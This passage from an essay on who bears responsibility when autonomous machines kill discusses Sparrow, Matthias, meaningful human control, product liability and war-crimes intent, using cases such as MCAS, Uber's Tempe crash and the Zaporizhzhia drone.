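Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and that morality and law will therefore have to adapt. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He writes that an army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin", and he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

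*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow and others, objects that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers partly answers this. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. However, most people would blame the commander for arming the child, which suggests they could also blame a commander for launching an autonomous aircraft.

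### Whether the known deaths fit the argument

The second premise is false for many of the machines that have killed people. MCAS and Patriot followed written rules, and engineers could have worked out what would happen if an angle-of-attack sensor gave a bad reading or if the criteria for identifying a missile were too broad.

Sparrow anticipated the situation Patriot crews faced. He described pilots who rely on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether they would be responsible if a label was wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little besides the label to go on, so much of the responsibility belongs to the people who set the labeling criteria and trained the crew to trust them.

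Uber's car in Tempe probably relied on a trained neural network, but nothing suggests it was still learning on the road. Matthias would reply that even a fixed network is a black box, because engineers can only feed it examples and watch what it does. He also argues that statistics don't solve the problem, because a particular lift may fail even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly.

A company can be responsible for taking a risk even if it can't foresee a particular error. Suppose a car's software fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 in tests, and the company's cars will meet a million pedestrians a year. The company should expect about 100 detection failures a year, and it has to decide whether its other safeguards make that acceptable.

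The reported test near Bakhmut does not fit the argument either. According to the drones' maker, the operators expected the drones to kill everything they saw in the area.

Sparrow doubted that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that people had chosen the petrol station, the type of target and when to launch. "There's not an enormous amount of choice going on there," he said. In 2007 he had compared existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. By that reasoning, the people who launched the drone are responsible for the three deaths. Sparrow still wants a ban, because he expects armies to hand over more and more decisions about targets to machines.

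### Answering for the decision to deploy

The artillery comparison suggests a general reply to the argument. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can still know that it is unpredictable and decide not to use it. American lawmakers seem to take this view. Duncan, in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, reports that a Senate defence bill calls on the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while leaving responsibility for using force with human commanders.

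Sparrow objects that holding the commander responsible treats a smart weapon as if it were merely inaccurate. Armies want such weapons because they expect them to choose targets well. But the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice.

His objection is reasonable if the commander took every precaution and the weapon had an excellent record. But people already accept that some deaths are nobody's fault, such as when a patient dies during a routine operation that the surgeon performed correctly. Matthias also accepts that accidents can be blameless. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the radio delay, society bears the cost and blames nobody.

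In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing, such as a general, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, and might make the general more careful about which weapons to approve. But the general would have no more control over the machine than before, so punishing him could still be unfair, even though he had agreed to it.

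### Organisations and complicated accidents

An organisation can be responsible for a decision even when none of its members knew enough to see the danger. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* considers autonomous weapons in terms of collective responsibility and the design of institutions. It argues that unpredictability does not necessarily rule out using a weapon under some restricted conditions.

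Boeing's work on MCAS shows why responsibility may have to be collective. The company's decisions about the software's power, hazard rating and testing were dangerous together, but each might have seemed reasonable to someone who did not know about the others. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge of conspiring to deceive regulators about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only employee charged, and in 2025 prosecutors dropped the charge against the company under a new agreement. The case was about what Boeing had told regulators, so it did not determine who was to blame for the 346 deaths.

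Some writers think autonomous machines only make an old problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of weapons, including artillery and strategic bombers, that have distanced the people who use force from the people they harm. It argues that AI accelerates this trend but does not fundamentally change the moral structure.

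This explains why it can be hard to find the person responsible. Matthias, however, claims that sometimes there is no such person. A complete record of Boeing's meetings might show who knew what about MCAS, but if nobody foresaw a robot dog's gallop, there is nobody for a record to identify.

Elke Schwarz does not think the replies have settled the matter. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs*, she argues that recent work has focused on making weapons comply with the law, although a lawful act can be unethical.

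### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, challenge the idea that more autonomy for a machine has to mean less control for people. They argue that people can control a machine without steering it or approving each action, if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the machine responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for acting. If children are near a target, for example, the machine has to detect them and hold its fire, because its users would want it to.
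- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the machine does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

A machine can seem to meet the tracking condition when it doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did well on new pictures, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

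They explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver. He may be unable to drive safely by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

Uber wanted its car to avoid people, but in Tempe the car did not respond properly to a person crossing away from a crosswalk, so it did not meet the tracking condition. Responsibility is still traceable to Rafaela Vasquez's decision to stream a television show while supervising the car, and to Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and delay hard braking.

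A person can be present without having meaningful control, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good intentions. The drone in Zaporizhzhia may have acted largely in line with its operators' reasons when it flew towards a petrol station full of civilians.

The two conditions are more useful for designing a machine than for assigning blame after a death. If a machine does not meet them, its owner should not have used it, and whoever decided to deploy it is responsible. No machine will respond to the facts every time, so designers also need to decide how reliably it must do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

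### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators will be wrongly blamed for the failures of machines over which they have limited control. She calls these operators "moral crumple zones", after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash. In her account, blaming them protects the company and the technology. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues note in *Robot Accident Investigation* that her examples come from aviation, nuclear power and automated vehicles.

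The Tempe case fits this account in one respect. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

But Elish's idea applies best to operators who could have done little to prevent an accident. Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. The criminal case was unfair mainly because it left out Uber's share.

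The officer an Army board wanted to reprimand over the F/A-18 shootdown is a better example, if Hawley is right that the officer did not mean to fire.

People blamed whoever was nearest the machine before autonomous machines existed, as NIOSH did with the die-casting operator in 1984. Civil courts can divide responsibility more evenly. In the Benavides case, the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

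### Defective products and negligent robots

In the Litton case, a jury awarded damages over the design of a storage machine. When a machine chooses its actions, a court could instead judge the choice, as it would judge a human driver's choice.

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) describes what was probably the first lawsuit alleging that an automated car itself had driven negligently. In December 2017, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began to change lanes in San Francisco at 12 mph. It then returned to its original lane and hit Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors.

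The table shows how different kinds of claim might have applied to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, and includes the EU rules for comparison. American states differ in how they define a design defect.

| Claim | What the victim's side must show | Possible argument in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent driving | The car was driven without reasonable care | A careful driver would have braked in time |
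| Design defect | Often, that a reasonable and safer design was available | Uber could have removed the one-second delay |
| Revised EU product liability | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the harm | People can expect a car to brake for someone crossing the road |

Many lawyers think that negligence and design defects will be too hard to prove when the fault could be anywhere in millions of lines of code. Casey disagrees, arguing that a court can infer fault from the circumstances. Under an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", an accident can be evidence of negligence even if nobody knows exactly what went wrong. Automated cars also keep detailed records. If the records show that a car detected a pedestrian for five seconds and did not brake, the victim's family may not need to find the faulty line of code.

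The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies only to products put on the market or into service after that date. Victims must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, as long as the victim shows that it is likely.

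The directive comes close to rejecting Matthias's view of liability. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer of the galloping robot dog could therefore have to pay even if nobody had predicted the gallop. However, in many countries a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

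A bad choice does not always prove that a product is defective. A car that is much safer than human drivers might still kill someone through a rare mistake, and a court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The victim's family might then need another way to get compensation. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries the vehicle causes, regardless of fault. The European Commission proposed rules to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

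Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 already allowed injured workers to claim compensation without proving that their employer was at fault. Such laws can ensure that a family gets money after a machine makes a fatal choice no one could have foreseen, but they do not establish whether anyone did wrong.

### Intent and war crimes

Criminal responsibility depends much more on what a person knew and wanted. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a crime generally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a death if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

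In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that this fits autonomous weapons badly. He writes that the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone "selected a target category, not a victim", and asks who intended the three deaths. He thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a weapon kills people unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

Suppose a commander launches a drone to destroy military lorries, but it hits a school bus and kills children. The drone had rarely made mistakes in tests, and the commander did not intend the deaths or know they would happen. A prosecutor might prove that launching the drone was reckless, but recklessness is generally not enough for a conviction under Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

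The opposing view is that launching the weapon is the attack, so whoever launches it is responsible for taking precautions and for what follows. Castellanos-Jankiewicz acknowledges this position but thinks human control becomes an illusion once a jammed drone is flying alone behind enemy lines.

The opposing view is more convincing in the Zaporizhzhia case. Someone who bombs a block of flats can intend to kill the residents without knowing who they are, so selecting a category of target doesn't rule out intent. If the petrol station had no military use, deliberately attacking it was a war crime whether or not the software ever selected a tank. If it was a legitimate target, a prosecutor could still ask whether the operators knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

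Cases like the school bus are harder, and convicting a commander may not be the best response. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He notes that the draft before the Geneva conference in November 2026 assigned no responsibility to those companies.

### What investigators need

Winfield and colleagues describe accident investigation as finding out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In aviation, safety investigators work separately from people who assign blame or liability, and rules restrict using their evidence to punish people. Staff are more likely to be open about mistakes if their answers won't be used to discipline them.

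Investigators often use the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes line up. In Tempe, there were holes in the car's software, its operator's attention and Uber's oversight. The model helps investigators identify what to repair, but it does not determine how much blame each person deserves.

Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses at home. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer might not have the means to investigate. The researchers propose equipment and procedures for investigating robot accidents as rigorously as air accidents. Winfield and co-author Marina Jirotka had suggested in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record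 what the robot sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions.

A recorder would show what the robot did, but investigators also need to know why. They can read written rules, but they have to test a neural network with examples. An exact copy of the network that was running at the time would let them feed it the recorded data and change one detail at a time. If the machine keeps learning, a copy made a week later might behave differently.

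Records are especially hard to recover from attack drones, because an explosion can destroy the recorder and the enemy may capture one that survives. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia have not published any such record. Armies could at least keep copies of the software, target list and test results on the ground. In a prosecution, these copies could help show what the operators knew about the drone's likely mistakes when they launched it.
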